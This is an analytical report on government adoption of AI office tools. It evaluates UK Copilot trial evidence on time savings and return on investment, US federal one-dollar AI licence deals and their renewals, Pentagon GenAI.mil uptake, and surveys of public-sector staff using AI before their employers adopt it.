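Towards the end of the trial, GDS asked participants how much time Copilot saved them on an average day. They chose a band, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. Analysts gave each reply the midpoint of its band, or 60 minutes for the top band. The average was 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year.

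To answer the question, a user has to guess how long the same work would have taken without Copilot. The person guessing probably likes the tool, since 82% of respondents said they would not want to go back to working without it. People may also remember the email that Copilot drafted in seconds better than the minutes they spent correcting it.

About 36% of licence holders replied to the survey, and they were not typical. Only 2% of them had never used Copilot, while about 20% of all licence holders with usage data had not used it in the previous 30 days. If those inactive staff saved no time and everyone else resembled the respondents, the average time saved falls to about 21 minutes. If everyone who did not reply saved no time, it falls to nine minutes.

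Ministers chose the most generous interpretation of the results. The UK government's press release *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks* applied the 26-minute saving to all 20,000 participants and said this was equivalent to giving 1,130 people a full year back. It also quoted a work coach from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) who had taken part in the trial, although DWP's evaluators say that no Jobcentre staff had access to the version being tested. The work coach may have used the less capable free version that DWP gave all its staff in April 2025.

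The trial was more informative about use. Adoption, loosely defined as at least one interaction in 30 days, reached 83% in October and stayed at around 80%. Use peaked at 71% of licence holders in Teams and at no more than 24% in Excel or PowerPoint. GDS could not find out what people did with the time they saved. The Australian government's Copilot trial also relied on participants' own estimates, which Australia's Digital Transformation Agency warned could be too high or too low.

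### Comparing users with colleagues

DWP's evaluators tried to replace the imagined counterfactual with a real one. In February 2025 they surveyed everyone with a licence, and in March they surveyed a sample of staff without one, choosing people in similar grades and business areas. Staff reported how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. The evaluators then estimated an equation of this form:

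Yᵢ = α + βTᵢ + γXᵢ + εᵢ

Here Yᵢ is person i's result, Tᵢ is 1 for people with a licence and 0 for everyone else, Xᵢ stands for characteristics such as grade and age, and εᵢ is the part of the result the equation does not explain. The estimate of interest is β, the difference in results between people with and without a licence after adjusting for those characteristics.

The evaluators estimated that Copilot users saved 10 minutes a day without controls, and 11 minutes after controlling for business area, grade, gender, age, job and health. The estimate rose to 19 minutes when they also controlled for interest in AI. They explain that people who are keen on AI tend to spend longer on these tasks anyway, so a simple comparison understates the benefit. They had committed to the fullest version of the equation before collecting any data, so they did not choose it for its result.

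The adjustment is still fragile. Users had to recall, after months with Copilot, how interested they had been before they got it, and people who grew to like the tool may have overestimated their earlier interest. The two groups also differed more in their interest than in anything else the evaluators measured, so there were relatively few equally keen non-users to compare with. A cautious reader could put the saving anywhere between 10 and 19 minutes.

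Even then, it isn't clear what the 19 minutes refers to. The evaluators estimated a separate saving for each of eight tasks, from nine minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for searching, and 19 is the average. Someone who did all eight in a day would save 155 minutes, over a third of their working time, which is hard to believe. Some of the gap between the two groups probably comes from differences in how they filled in the survey.

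DWP also asked its Copilot users how much time they saved. Thirty per cent said more than an hour a day, 33% said 30 to 60 minutes, and 27% said less than 30 minutes. Under GDS's midpoint method, those answers average about 37 minutes, nearly twice the estimate from the comparison with non-users. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap suggests that self-reported savings should be adjusted down substantially.

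Users also rated their job satisfaction 0.56 points higher than non-users did on a seven-point scale, after adjustment, and the quality of their work 0.49 points higher. Those benefits may matter as much to a department as the time saved, but they are even harder to put in a budget.

### Subtracting wasted work

The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) asked its Copilot licence holders to keep a diary for one week in November 2024. They recorded each task they used Copilot for, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without it. They also recorded whether they used the output and whether they would have done the task at all without Copilot. If either answer was no, the analysts counted all the time spent on the task as a loss.

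Suppose someone spends half an hour making an image with Copilot that would have taken two hours by hand, and then never uses it. A survey of time savings might record a gain of an hour and a half, but DBT recorded a loss of half an hour. The correction changed some tasks much more than others:

| Task | Hours saved, as reported | Hours saved, after deductions |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
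| Summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

DBT did not turn these into a daily figure, but its data allow a rough one. Multiplying the average saving for each task by the number of times people recorded it gives about two hours per diarist over the week, or 24 minutes a working day. Without the deductions, the figure would be about 56 minutes, so more than half of the reported saving came from work that nobody used or would otherwise have done. The deductions may be too harsh, since a meeting summary can be useful even if no one would have written it by hand.

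The 24 minutes is close to GDS's 26, partly by luck. DBT's evaluators warn against comparing their findings with other departments' because each department chose its own methods and aims. The diarists were also keener than most licence holders. Volunteers were about twice as likely to return a diary as people given a licence at random, and Microsoft's usage data showed that licence holders averaged only 1.14 Copilot actions per working day.

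To check the diaries, researchers watched 11 people do invented tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and a second analyst scored the results without knowing who had used it. Copilot users summarised two reports in 13 minutes instead of 42, and more accurately. Emails took about the same time either way. Copilot users made slides in 11 minutes instead of 19, but these scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others' slides scored 5. In Excel, Copilot users were slower and less accurate. With only two or three people in each group, one unusually skilled person could have produced any of these differences. The slides still show why time alone is a poor measure, because somebody would have to spend the eight minutes saved, and probably more, fixing them.

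DBT found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, and colleagues of the users had not noticed any improvement. These findings are only weak evidence that productivity did not rise, because the evaluators spoke to only six such colleagues and say that productivity gains were not a key aim and that they collected little data on them.

DBT could also have run a much better test. About 300 people had received their licences at random, so comparing their output with that of colleagues not picked in the draw would have avoided the problem of keen volunteers that affected DWP's evaluation. DBT instead used the random group to make its sample more representative, and found that these users were about as satisfied with Copilot as the volunteers were.

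### How little time pays for a licence

Break-even time is the working time a tool must save for its value to equal its cost. For a subscription it depends on three numbers:

break-even minutes per day = (L ÷ C) × d

L is the yearly cost of a licence, C is the yearly cost of employing the person who uses it, and d is the length of their working day in minutes. The number of working days in the year cancels out.

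DWP paid £82,194 for a year of early-access Copilot licences starting in September 2023, according to a notice on Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of contracts. GDS reports that no pilot before its own had more than 300 licences, so each one cost DWP at least £274. The National Audit Office's *Effective government workforce planning is key* puts staff costs at £260 billion for 6.2 million public employees, or about £42,000 each. With a 7.5-hour day, a £274 licence would break even if it saved 274 ÷ 42,000 × 450, or about 2.9 minutes, per working day.

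The daily time saving needed to break even is probably lower for head-office staff, because they tend to cost more than the average public employee. For someone who costs £60,000 a year, it would be 2.1 minutes. Training and unused licences raise it. A 90-minute course adds about 0.4 minutes a day in the first year, and active users must save enough time to cover the unused licences too. At DBT, about 64% of licence holders used Copilot in a typical week. If the others saved nothing, each active user had to save 4.6 minutes a day.

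All the trials reported savings well above this level. But the calculation assumes a realisation share of 100%, with every saved minute turning into extra or better output. Dividing the break-even time by the time saved gives the lowest realisation share at which the licence pays for itself:

| Estimate | Minutes saved a day | Realisation share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service, as published | 26 | 11% |
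| Department for Business and Trade diaries, after deductions | 24 | 12% |
| Department for Work and Pensions, as published | 19 | 15% |
| The same, with no adjustment | 10 | 29% |
| Government Digital Service, if people who did not reply saved nothing | 9 | 32% |

Even on the most pessimistic estimate, the licence is worth its price if about a third of the saved time becomes useful work, and on the published estimates a sixth is enough.

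### What happens to the saved minutes

None of the three evaluations measured the realisation share. DWP came closest by asking users what they had done with the time they saved, and 89% of those who answered said they had put it into other work. But respondents could choose several answers, and someone who spent only one of their 19 saved minutes on other work could still have chosen that one. In interviews, some DWP staff described taking on projects they would not otherwise have had time for, and others described taking breaks they used to skip. Some DBT staff used the time to go for a walk at lunchtime.

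Auditors doubt that much of the time saved becomes output. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) argues that a few minutes here and there rarely add up to a usable block of time, and that speeding up one step does little when the work has to wait for approval. If five people must sign off a policy paper over two weeks, finishing the first draft a day sooner may not bring the decision forward. The guide gives no estimate of the realisation share, so it doesn't rule out the 11% to 32% that the licence needs.

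A department could try to measure it by giving Copilot to a random group of caseworkers and counting how many cases each group completes. The difficulty is that the licence breaks even if output rises by just 0.65%. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × (σ ÷ δ)²

where σ is how much output varies between people (its standard deviation) and δ is the difference that the test should detect. If σ is 20% of average output, detecting a 0.65% rise takes about 15,000 people in each group, far more than any of these departments had. If all 19 minutes became output, a rise of 4.2%, about 360 in each group would be enough. Measuring everyone's output before the trial would reduce both numbers.

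A department can therefore find out fairly cheaply whether Copilot is a great success, but it would have difficulty telling a tool that just pays for itself from one that does nothing. An ROI rule that requires a measured rise in output could block a tool that is worth buying, while one that accepts users' estimates will approve almost anything.

Neither version produces a cashable saving. If DWP's 3,549 licence holders each saved 19 minutes a day, they would free up time equivalent to 150 full-time jobs. Their licences, at £274 each, would cost about £970,000 a year, which DWP could cover by leaving 23 posts empty. But the saved time is spread in 19-minute pieces across 12 business areas, so managers would have to restructure their staff before leaving those posts empty. A commentary in Verdict, a technology publication, described such restructuring as much harder than buying new technology.

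Departments' own plans are modest. Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI* puts the Treasury's benchmark at a net saving of about 1.5% from AI and automation by 2028–29. Twenty-six minutes is 5.8% of a working day. If the Treasury's percentage refers to staff costs, the Treasury expects all its AI and automation together to save about a quarter as much. How much the saved time adds to national output depends on the same realisation share.

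### Results about an older product

The evaluators who worked hardest to find a fair comparison also took longest to publish:

| Evaluation | Trial ended | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 31 December 2024 | 2 June 2025 | 5 months |
| Department for Business and Trade | 30 December 2024 | 28 August 2025 | 8 months |
| Department for Work and Pensions | March 2025 | 29 January 2026 | 10 months |

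Microsoft changed Copilot partway through the GDS trial, adding agents (customised assistants that can draw on an organisation's own data) and renaming one of the main apps. Several departments were eager to try agents, but GDS left agents out of its analysis because they had arrived too late. Some departments found it hard to keep up with the changes. DWP's evaluators warn that newer versions may perform differently, and their users' answers were almost a year old when the evaluation was published.

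The delay most affects estimates of minutes saved, which go out of date quickly as the tool improves. What staff do with the spare time depends on how their offices work, which changes slowly, so the missing realisation share would have been more useful to measure. Agents could change that share too, because a tool that finishes a whole piece of work frees an hour at once, which is easier to use than a dozen five-minute gaps.

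Waiting for the evidence did not cost much in this case. Saving nineteen minutes a day is worth about £1,770 a year if all of that time becomes output. If 25% of it does, a licence gains about £170 a year after its cost, so waiting eight months loses about £110 per person. If only 5% does, buying the licence loses about £185 a year. Both losses are small next to a salary, and a department can cancel a yearly subscription, so it could sensibly buy licences and evaluate them at the same time.

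### What the departments did next

DBT's users lost their licences in December 2024 because the pilot had reached its scheduled end, not because of its findings. The department published its evaluation eight months later. Some users, especially those with disabilities, found it hard to go back to working without Copilot. In September 2025, Thomas and Woolgar wrote on the department's blog that colleagues were still assessing Copilot's value for money and environmental impact (*Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*).

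The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gave all its staff the free version of Copilot in April 2025, right after its trial of the paid version. The free version cannot search the department's own data, and DWP's evaluators did not study it. *An evaluation of DWP's Microsoft Copilot 365 trial* (2026), the page that introduces the evaluation, says the research was meant to provide a sound basis for decisions on AI investment, training and policy. When the page was published, staff had already been using the free version for nine months. Because the free version has no licence fee to justify, a return-on-investment test would do little to hold back its adoption.

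HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax department, also took part in the GDS trial and had the largest rollout of the participating departments. *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (Horton, 2025) reported that it was starting with 32,000 licences in 2025 and would have 50,000 in 2026, after a pilot that projected savings of two million hours a year. Spread over those licences, the savings come to 11 to 17 minutes per person per working day, well below the 26 minutes in the press release. HMRC staff must complete 90 minutes of training before they can turn on their licence.

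The National Health Service moved faster still. *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* (Constantin, 2026) describes a rollout in June 2026 that followed a trial with 30,000 people and a reported saving of 43 minutes a day. According to Healthcare Management's *NHS England announces Microsoft 365 Copilot roll out*, the NHS aimed to finish by October, with each hospital trust receiving licences in proportion to its headcount. The National Audit Office found in May 2026 that Copilot was the main approved AI tool in central government.

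In these cases, access grew based on users' reports, and DWP's more careful comparison came too late to affect the first decisions. If there was an ROI requirement, survey evidence was enough to meet it.

### Why other pilots do not scale

Copilot has spread unusually widely for an AI tool in government. In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which checks whether the government spends money well, found few examples of AI that departments had adopted successfully at scale. Its report, *Use of AI in Government*, draws on a National Audit Office survey of 87 public bodies, published a year earlier, in which 37% had deployed some AI and 70% were piloting or planning it.

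An official from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes GDS, told the committee that "you want to run pilots, work out what works and then scale them". The committee complained that DSIT had no systematic way of collecting and sharing what departments had learned from their pilots, so departments risked learning the same lessons several times. DSIT was testing an online AI Knowledge Hub that might help. The Copilot trials illustrate this problem because three teams studied the same software at the same time, and one of them says nobody should compare the results.

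The committee put more weight on practical obstacles than on proving a return. In the survey, 62% of the bodies said access to good data was a barrier, and 70% had trouble hiring or keeping people with AI skills. About half of the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. Twenty-one of the 72 outdated systems the government considered most dangerous still had no funding for repairs.

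An office assistant avoids most of these problems. It works inside software that staff already have, and a department can give it to more of them by buying licences. By contrast, a system that decides which passport applications need further checks has to connect to old databases and change what caseworkers do. The National Audit Office's *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI* pointed out in 2024 that large benefits would require changes to business processes. Copilot can therefore reach half a million people without leading to embedded adoption, in which an institution rebuilds a procedure around the tool. DWP's users mostly said it made their existing work quicker.

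The committee asked DSIT to set up a way of sharing lessons from pilots and to explain how it would choose which products to expand. In May 2026 the department's permanent secretary wrote that most of the deadlines for the committee's recommendations had slipped from early 2026 to the autumn or later, mainly because of limited resources, according to a summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). HMRC had begun handing out its 32,000 licences seven months before the letter.

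In its 2026 guide, the National Audit Office advises departments to treat pilots as a way of learning, expect some to fail, and know how they will decide whether to stop, expand or redesign them. It says that judging experiments by the value-for-money test used for established technology is a "major flaw". That criticism fits an untried system for assessing benefit claims better than it fits Copilot, a cheap subscription with a known price and a break-even time of a few minutes. The ordinary test works for Copilot, but departments lack the number that the test most depends on.

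Costs are often missing as well. Gareth Davies, head of the National Audit Office, said in his 2026 speech to Parliament that public bodies need to be open about what their services cost before they can show that AI has made them more productive (Government Transformation, *NAO chief urges Whitehall to pair AI with cost transparency*, 2026). DWP could not say what its fraud model had cost, and DBT published its Copilot evaluation without a value-for-money figure.

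## One-dollar AI licences in US agencies, 2025 to 2026

The British departments had to find money for Copilot. American agencies had an easier decision because, starting in August 2025, GSA, the federal purchasing agency, persuaded the main AI companies to charge the government almost nothing for a year. If the price of a licence had been holding agencies back, they should have adopted AI quickly once the price fell to a dollar.

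GSA arranged the offers through OneGov, a programme in which it negotiates one price for the whole government. The first deal, which GSA (2025) announced on 6 August, gave any federal agency ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1, plus 60 days of unlimited use of OpenAI's advanced models. Six days later GSA (2025) announced that Anthropic would offer Claude at the same price for up to a year to Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch. Google then offered Gemini for $0.47 per agency, and GSA described the terms as valid through 2026.

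At such prices almost any tool passes an ROI test. If an hour of staff time costs $50, a $1 licence for a whole agency pays for itself once a single employee has saved 72 seconds. GSA's documents are inconsistent about whether the price is per agency or per user. By May 2026 its website listed ChatGPT at $1 per user, which would still cost an agency of 10,000 people only $10,000. An hour of training for the same staff would take $500,000 of working time.

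The deals left the other hurdles in place. According to GSA's *OneGov IT*, agencies must still obtain quotes, document the competition and follow their own approval policies. They also need a security authorisation. The White House was urging agencies to use AI throughout this period, so any rise in adoption may be partly due to that pressure as well as to the price.

### Orders, access and users

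By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for the AI offers, and a GSA official said the orders had made the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). In September, GSA (2026) put the number at roughly 3.5 million federal employees. Neither figure shows how many people used the tools. If GSA added up the staff covered by each order, it counted people twice when their agency ordered both ChatGPT and Gemini.

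Usage figures are scarcer and less clear. In August 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson told FedScoop that the company had over 1 million users across federal, state and local government. A month later OpenAI announced that over 1 million government employees already had access to ChatGPT (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). The company seems to have described the same million people first as users and then as licence holders. The number of federal employees who regularly used ChatGPT under the deal could therefore be far below a million.

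Access spread fast, reaching 3.4 million people within nine months of the first offer. The near-zero price may not have been necessary for this, since England's health service also planned to give half a million staff paid Copilot licences within months.

### What the $1.4 billion saving measures

GSA says OneGov has saved the government about $1.68 billion, including about $1.4 billion from AI agreements. The AI saving is about $400 for each of 3.5 million employees. GSA advertises OneGov's savings as discounts off standard prices, so the $1.4 billion is most likely the difference between the licences' normal price and what agencies paid.

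If an agency with 10,000 staff pays $1 for a tool that normally costs $400 a person, this method records a saving of $4 million. The agency's spending has fallen by only $400,000 if it would otherwise have bought 1,000 licences at full price, and not at all if it would have bought none. The reported saving is $4 million in each case, even if no staff use the tool.

A return on use would instead compare the value of the extra work staff did with the full cost of the tool, including training and oversight. At $50 an hour, an employee would produce $400 of value by turning eight saved hours a year, or about two minutes a working day, into useful work. The British trials reported much larger time savings, so OneGov may have returned more than $1.4 billion, but it may also have returned very little. The official figure can't show which is true because it is based on prices, not on what staff did.

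### The autumn 2026 renewals

The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offers were all due to end on 30 September 2026. OpenAI was the first to agree new terms. Since 1 October, agencies have paid for ChatGPT by the token, a small unit of text used to measure usage, at half the normal price. They pay no platform fee and have no minimum commitment, and OpenAI has waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month. The offer also covers state, local and tribal governments, and OpenAI estimates that about 23 million people are eligible.

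In February 2026 the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and GSA removed Claude from its purchasing schedule. According to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), GSA also terminated the OneGov deal. Claude was by then available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers. A federal court paused the order on 26 March, and GSA restored the company's products (GSA, 2026). Agencies lost official access to Claude for a month for reasons unrelated to its price or return.

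In September Anthropic extended its offer of $1 per user by one month (Robles, 2026, *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month*). On 27 October GSA announced the replacement, a 40% discount on metered use with no minimum purchase (FedScoop, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

Google has extended its promotional price twice. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports that the first extension ran out on 15 November and that GSA's website showed the second two days later. According to a reseller's page, customers must renew at a per-user price when the promotion ends, so agencies that rely on Gemini may start paying per user in March.

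GSA also runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try several companies' models. It was free from August 2025 until about the start of September 2026, when Will (2026), in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*, noticed the new charges. The current prices below come from GSA's *Buy SI*, last updated on 25 November. SI stands for super intelligence, the administration's new name for AI.

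| Product | Promotional price | Price in December 2026 | Offer ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off metered use | December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per agency | 40% off metered use | January 2029 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| Grok (xAI) | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |
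| USAi | Free | Platform fee plus the cost of use | No date listed |

USAi charges agencies for access to models from companies they can also buy from directly. According to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026), Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, argues that the platform spares agencies months of security approval and procurement, as well as long trials that fast-improving models make pointless. He contrasted this with the cloud, which he said took agencies decades to adopt. If agencies keep paying the platform fee, that would be fairly good evidence that they find approvals a bigger obstacle than the price of the models. A fall in use would be harder to interpret, because agencies might have moved to the discounted ChatGPT or Claude.

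### Budgeting for a metered tool

Under the one-dollar deals, an extra question to ChatGPT cost the agency nothing. Now that use is metered, a question costs a little, and a long task for an AI agent can cost a good deal more. Metering suits a return test in some ways. Staff who never open the tool add nothing to the bill, whereas unused Copilot licences in Britain did. A manager can also compare the cost of a single task with the time it saves. If staff time costs $50 an hour, a task that uses $0.40 of tokens breaks even if it saves 29 seconds, and an agent's task costing $20 breaks even at 24 minutes.

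The yearly total is much harder to predict. Suppose 9,500 of an agency's 10,000 staff each use $2 of tokens a month, and the other 500 each use $150 running AI agents. The bill is $94,000 a month, or about $1.1 million a year, and 5% of the staff account for 80% of it. If another 500 people start using as much as the heavy users, the bill rises to about $2 million a year. Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said in August that a small group of heavy users can turn a company's successful adoption into a budgeting problem. Gartner, another research firm, blames suppliers for not explaining clearly how they count and bill tokens.

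The federal budget schedule makes this worse. Agencies had to submit their fiscal 2027 budget requests about a month after the first one-dollar deal, and a year before OpenAI announced its metered price. Congress then extended funding at fiscal 2026 levels until 11 December, so agencies have started paying for metered AI out of budgets from a year when AI cost them a dollar.

GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review consumption regularly. A limit works like a year-round ROI gate, and it affects the heaviest users first. Some of them will be wasting tokens, and others will be getting the most value from the tool. A manager who sees only token counts cannot tell them apart, so measuring output is more urgent under metered billing than it was under a flat licence.

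### Cheap entry and bargaining power

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, warned in March 2026 that the one-dollar prices made adoption look nearly free while the real costs would come later. Federal purchasing rules caution against suppliers who bid below cost to win a customer and recover the money afterwards. In her view, agencies had little technical reason to stay with one product, but staff would build habits and store projects in it, and changing suppliers would mean undoing all of that. FedScoop quotes her conclusion: "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal."

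Her argument has a simple form. An agency has reason to leave its supplier only if

P > R + S

where P is the supplier's price, R is a rival's price for an equivalent tool, and S is the cost of switching, including retraining and lost work. If a rival charges $200 per person a year and switching costs $150 per person, the supplier can charge almost $350 before leaving pays off within a year. Spread over three years, the switching cost adds only $50 a year. The yearly budget cycle may therefore strengthen a supplier's hand, since it encourages officials to look at the cost of leaving within a single year. Tillipman wants agencies to secure later prices and exit rights before staff come to depend on a tool.

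Ask Sage, a company that helps organisations use AI from several suppliers, had made a similar complaint in August 2025. Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) describes its formal protests, in which it alleged that the deals broke pricing and competition rules and would lock agencies in. Ask Sage had a commercial interest in the outcome, and the deals went ahead.

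GSA responds that the low prices let agencies run trials. Laura Stanton, then head of its purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted to try the technology "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". In August, a NASA official said OneGov had helped the agency prove value, and a GSA official said some agencies had used the offers to negotiate their own contracts, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026).

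Stanton's argument resembles the British case for staged funding, which depends on officials being willing to stop. Tillipman worries that after a year of daily use, stopping becomes too expensive. GSA also made the trial less informative, because an agency that gives everyone a tool at once has no comparison group. OpenAI's new agreement requires the company to give GSA data on use and cost savings, with a progress check after a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026). The reported savings may again turn out to be discounts.

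So far the renewals have gone better for agencies than Tillipman feared, though the evidence is thin. OpenAI and Anthropic both offered discounts lasting more than two years with no minimum spending, so an agency can keep both and move work between them, which lowers S. But the suppliers set the normal prices that the discounts apply to, and two more years of use will make agencies more dependent. The end of the two offers, within weeks of each other around the start of 2029, will be a better test of her prediction.

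### GenAI.mil and adoption by instruction

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, promoted AI more through its leaders than through low prices. In December 2025 it put the GenAI.mil platform on its computers, at first with Google's Gemini models. Posters in the Pentagon said the department highly encouraged employees to use it. Within about two months, five of the six military services had formally made GenAI.mil their main AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* (2026).

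The Pentagon had 80,000 AI users in December and 1.5 million people using GenAI.mil by June, according to its chief technology officer (DefenseScoop, 2026). By the end of August the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, and the department was adding ChatGPT and Grok (Fortune, 2026). Graham (2026) reported in late September that the platform had more than 2 million users in one week. On the logistic curve from the start of this report, growth from 80,000 to 1.5 million of 3 million people in six months implies a steepness of about 7 a year, compared with 0.8 in the example there.

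These counts mostly include anyone who has tried the platform. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) described the June figure as daily users, which cannot be right. By late May users had sent about 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is around 350,000 a day since the launch, so at most about that many people can have used the platform on an average day. It is also about 44 prompts for each of the 1.3 million users at the time, or fewer than two a week. People have probably used it more often since then, because Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, found a sizeable group of frequent users by September.

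The Next Web credits the growth to clearer directives and the arrival of Gemini, which came too close together for their effects to be separated. But civilian agencies also had several good models at a nominal price, and they have no comparable record of use. That is some reason to think that instructions from senior leaders affect use more than cutting the last few hundred dollars from a licence's price, which is in line with what federal technologists told Brookings about their pilots.

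The department also has a small example of embedded adoption. In June it moved GAMECHANGER, its tool for searching its own policies, to GenAI.mil, so staff now look up rules there. According to the Department of War (2026), users had also deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents within six months. The number of agents is weak evidence of how much work goes through them, since a person can make one in an afternoon and never use it again.

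### Whether agencies rebuilt their work

Civilian agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, which is the closest thing to a record of embedded adoption. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that the 2025 inventory covers 41 agencies and lists more than 3,600 uses, 69% more than in 2024. The 2024 total was therefore about 2,130, up from about 700 in 2023. Agencies added about 1,400 uses in 2024, before the one-dollar licences, and about 1,500 in 2025.

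That is hardly an acceleration, but the offers began only in August 2025, so most staff had no time to build anything with them before the end of the year. Reporting instructions also changed in both years. The 2026 inventory will be the first to cover a full year of one-dollar licences.

Nearly 60% of the listed uses with a known stage were pilots or had not reached deployment. Where agencies reported who built the system, contractors worked on 72% of the deployed uses but only about half of those still in preparation. Agencies may be able to build a prototype with a cheap licence and their own staff but need to hire a contractor to finish it. If so, a one-dollar licence removes only a small part of the cost of embedding AI in ordinary work.

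The 13 largest agencies' share of reported uses also rose, from 69% in 2024 to 76% in 2025. The 11 small agencies that reported, each with fewer than 1,000 employees, had 60 uses between them. Relative to their size, small agencies that report any AI may be using it as intensively as large ones. For example, an agency with 500 staff and five uses has ten per 1,000 employees, while one with 100,000 staff and 211 uses has about two. The clearer divide is between the agencies that report AI uses and the many that report none.

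Spending is far more concentrated than use. Dawson, Denford and Desouza (2026) reviewed contracts in *Federal AI Spending in 2026* and found that the money agencies had committed to AI rose from $675 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026. The contracts' potential value, which counts everything agencies could buy under them, rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion. The Defense Department held 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts and 98.9% of that potential value, which leaves about $1 billion for all other agencies.

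The totals depend heavily on what analysts count as AI. GovWin IQ's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) puts federal AI contract spending at $5.6 billion over three years. That averages almost $1.9 billion a year, nearly three times the $675 million that Dawson and colleagues found for 2024. Some of this spending began with a supplier's offer. GAO found that companies sometimes introduced AI to agencies that had not stated any requirement for it, although a business case is supposed to begin with a problem.

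Brookings (2026) found that 17 of 441 agencies had AI contracts in 2022, 23 in 2024 and 28 in 2026. An agency that gave all its staff ChatGPT for $1 would add almost nothing to the spending totals, so contract data understate access and give almost no information about use. Metered billing should make the data more informative from fiscal 2027, because agencies will then pay more when their staff use the tools more.

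## Staff who use AI before their institution adopts it

Contracts, inventories and licence counts cover AI that agencies have bought or approved. They leave out a teacher's use of a free chatbot to draft letters to parents. If many public employees work this way, a forecaster who dates adoption from formal approvals will forecast the first effects of AI later than they occur.

### How far use runs ahead

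The broadest evidence comes from *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026), by a team based mainly at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. In March 2025 the team asked 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries whether they had used AI at work and whether their organisation had adopted it. They published the results in November 2026.

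| Region | Had used generative AI at work | Said their organisation had adopted AI | Minimum share using it without adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 84% | Just over 50% | About 33% |
| United States | 70% | 32% | 38% |
| Seven EU countries | 65% | 19% | 46% |
| United Kingdom | 55% | 36% | 19% |

The last column is calculated by subtraction. In the EU, 19% of the sample said their organisation had adopted AI. Even if all of them used generative AI, at least another 46% of the sample must have used it in organisations that, as far as they knew, had not adopted any AI. The gap was widest in EU education, where 86% of staff had used some form of AI and 22% said their organisation had adopted it.

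The figures for AI use are probably too high. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and did not weight the answers to match each country's workforce. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents were under 40, and everyone answered in English. The figures also include people who had stopped using AI, about one in seven of those who had ever used it.

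Other surveys found less use. *Artificial Intelligence in the Workforce* (Young, 2025) reported that 46% of 2,000 American state and local government employees used AI in January 2025, in a survey weighted to match that workforce. The Public Service Commission's 2025 census of New Zealand public servants found that 33% had used AI for work and 14% used it regularly.

The adoption figures are also uncertain, since staff may not know what their employer has bought. In Young's survey, 48% rated their department's AI adoption as moderate or advanced, slightly more than the share who used AI themselves. The true gap in the United States may therefore be much smaller than 38 points.

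There is stronger evidence that staff often start using AI without being told to. Young found that 34% said their employer mandated their use and 56% said it was their team's preference. In New Zealand, the Public Service Association (2025), a union, reported that 94% of the AI users it surveyed had started on their own initiative.

Comparing the share of workers who use AI with the share of institutions that do can also make staff seem ahead of their employers when they aren't. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that about 55% of American workers had used AI on the job by March 2026. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* reports that only 19.8% of firms used it in May. But the second figure counts a firm with four employees as much as one with 40,000, and large firms are more likely to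 use AI, so both figures could be right even if no one used AI without their employer's knowledge. The Turing survey avoids this problem because both of its figures are shares of workers.

### How quickly use grew

In the UK, generative AI use in the Turing team's surveys rose from 22% in 2023 to 55% in 2025. The first survey, described in *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* (2024), covered 938 people in education, health, social work and the emergency services, while the second covered the whole public sector. But about 75% of the second UK sample worked in similar fields. Even if everyone else in that sample had used generative AI, at least about 40% of the people in those fields must have used it, nearly double the 2023 figure.

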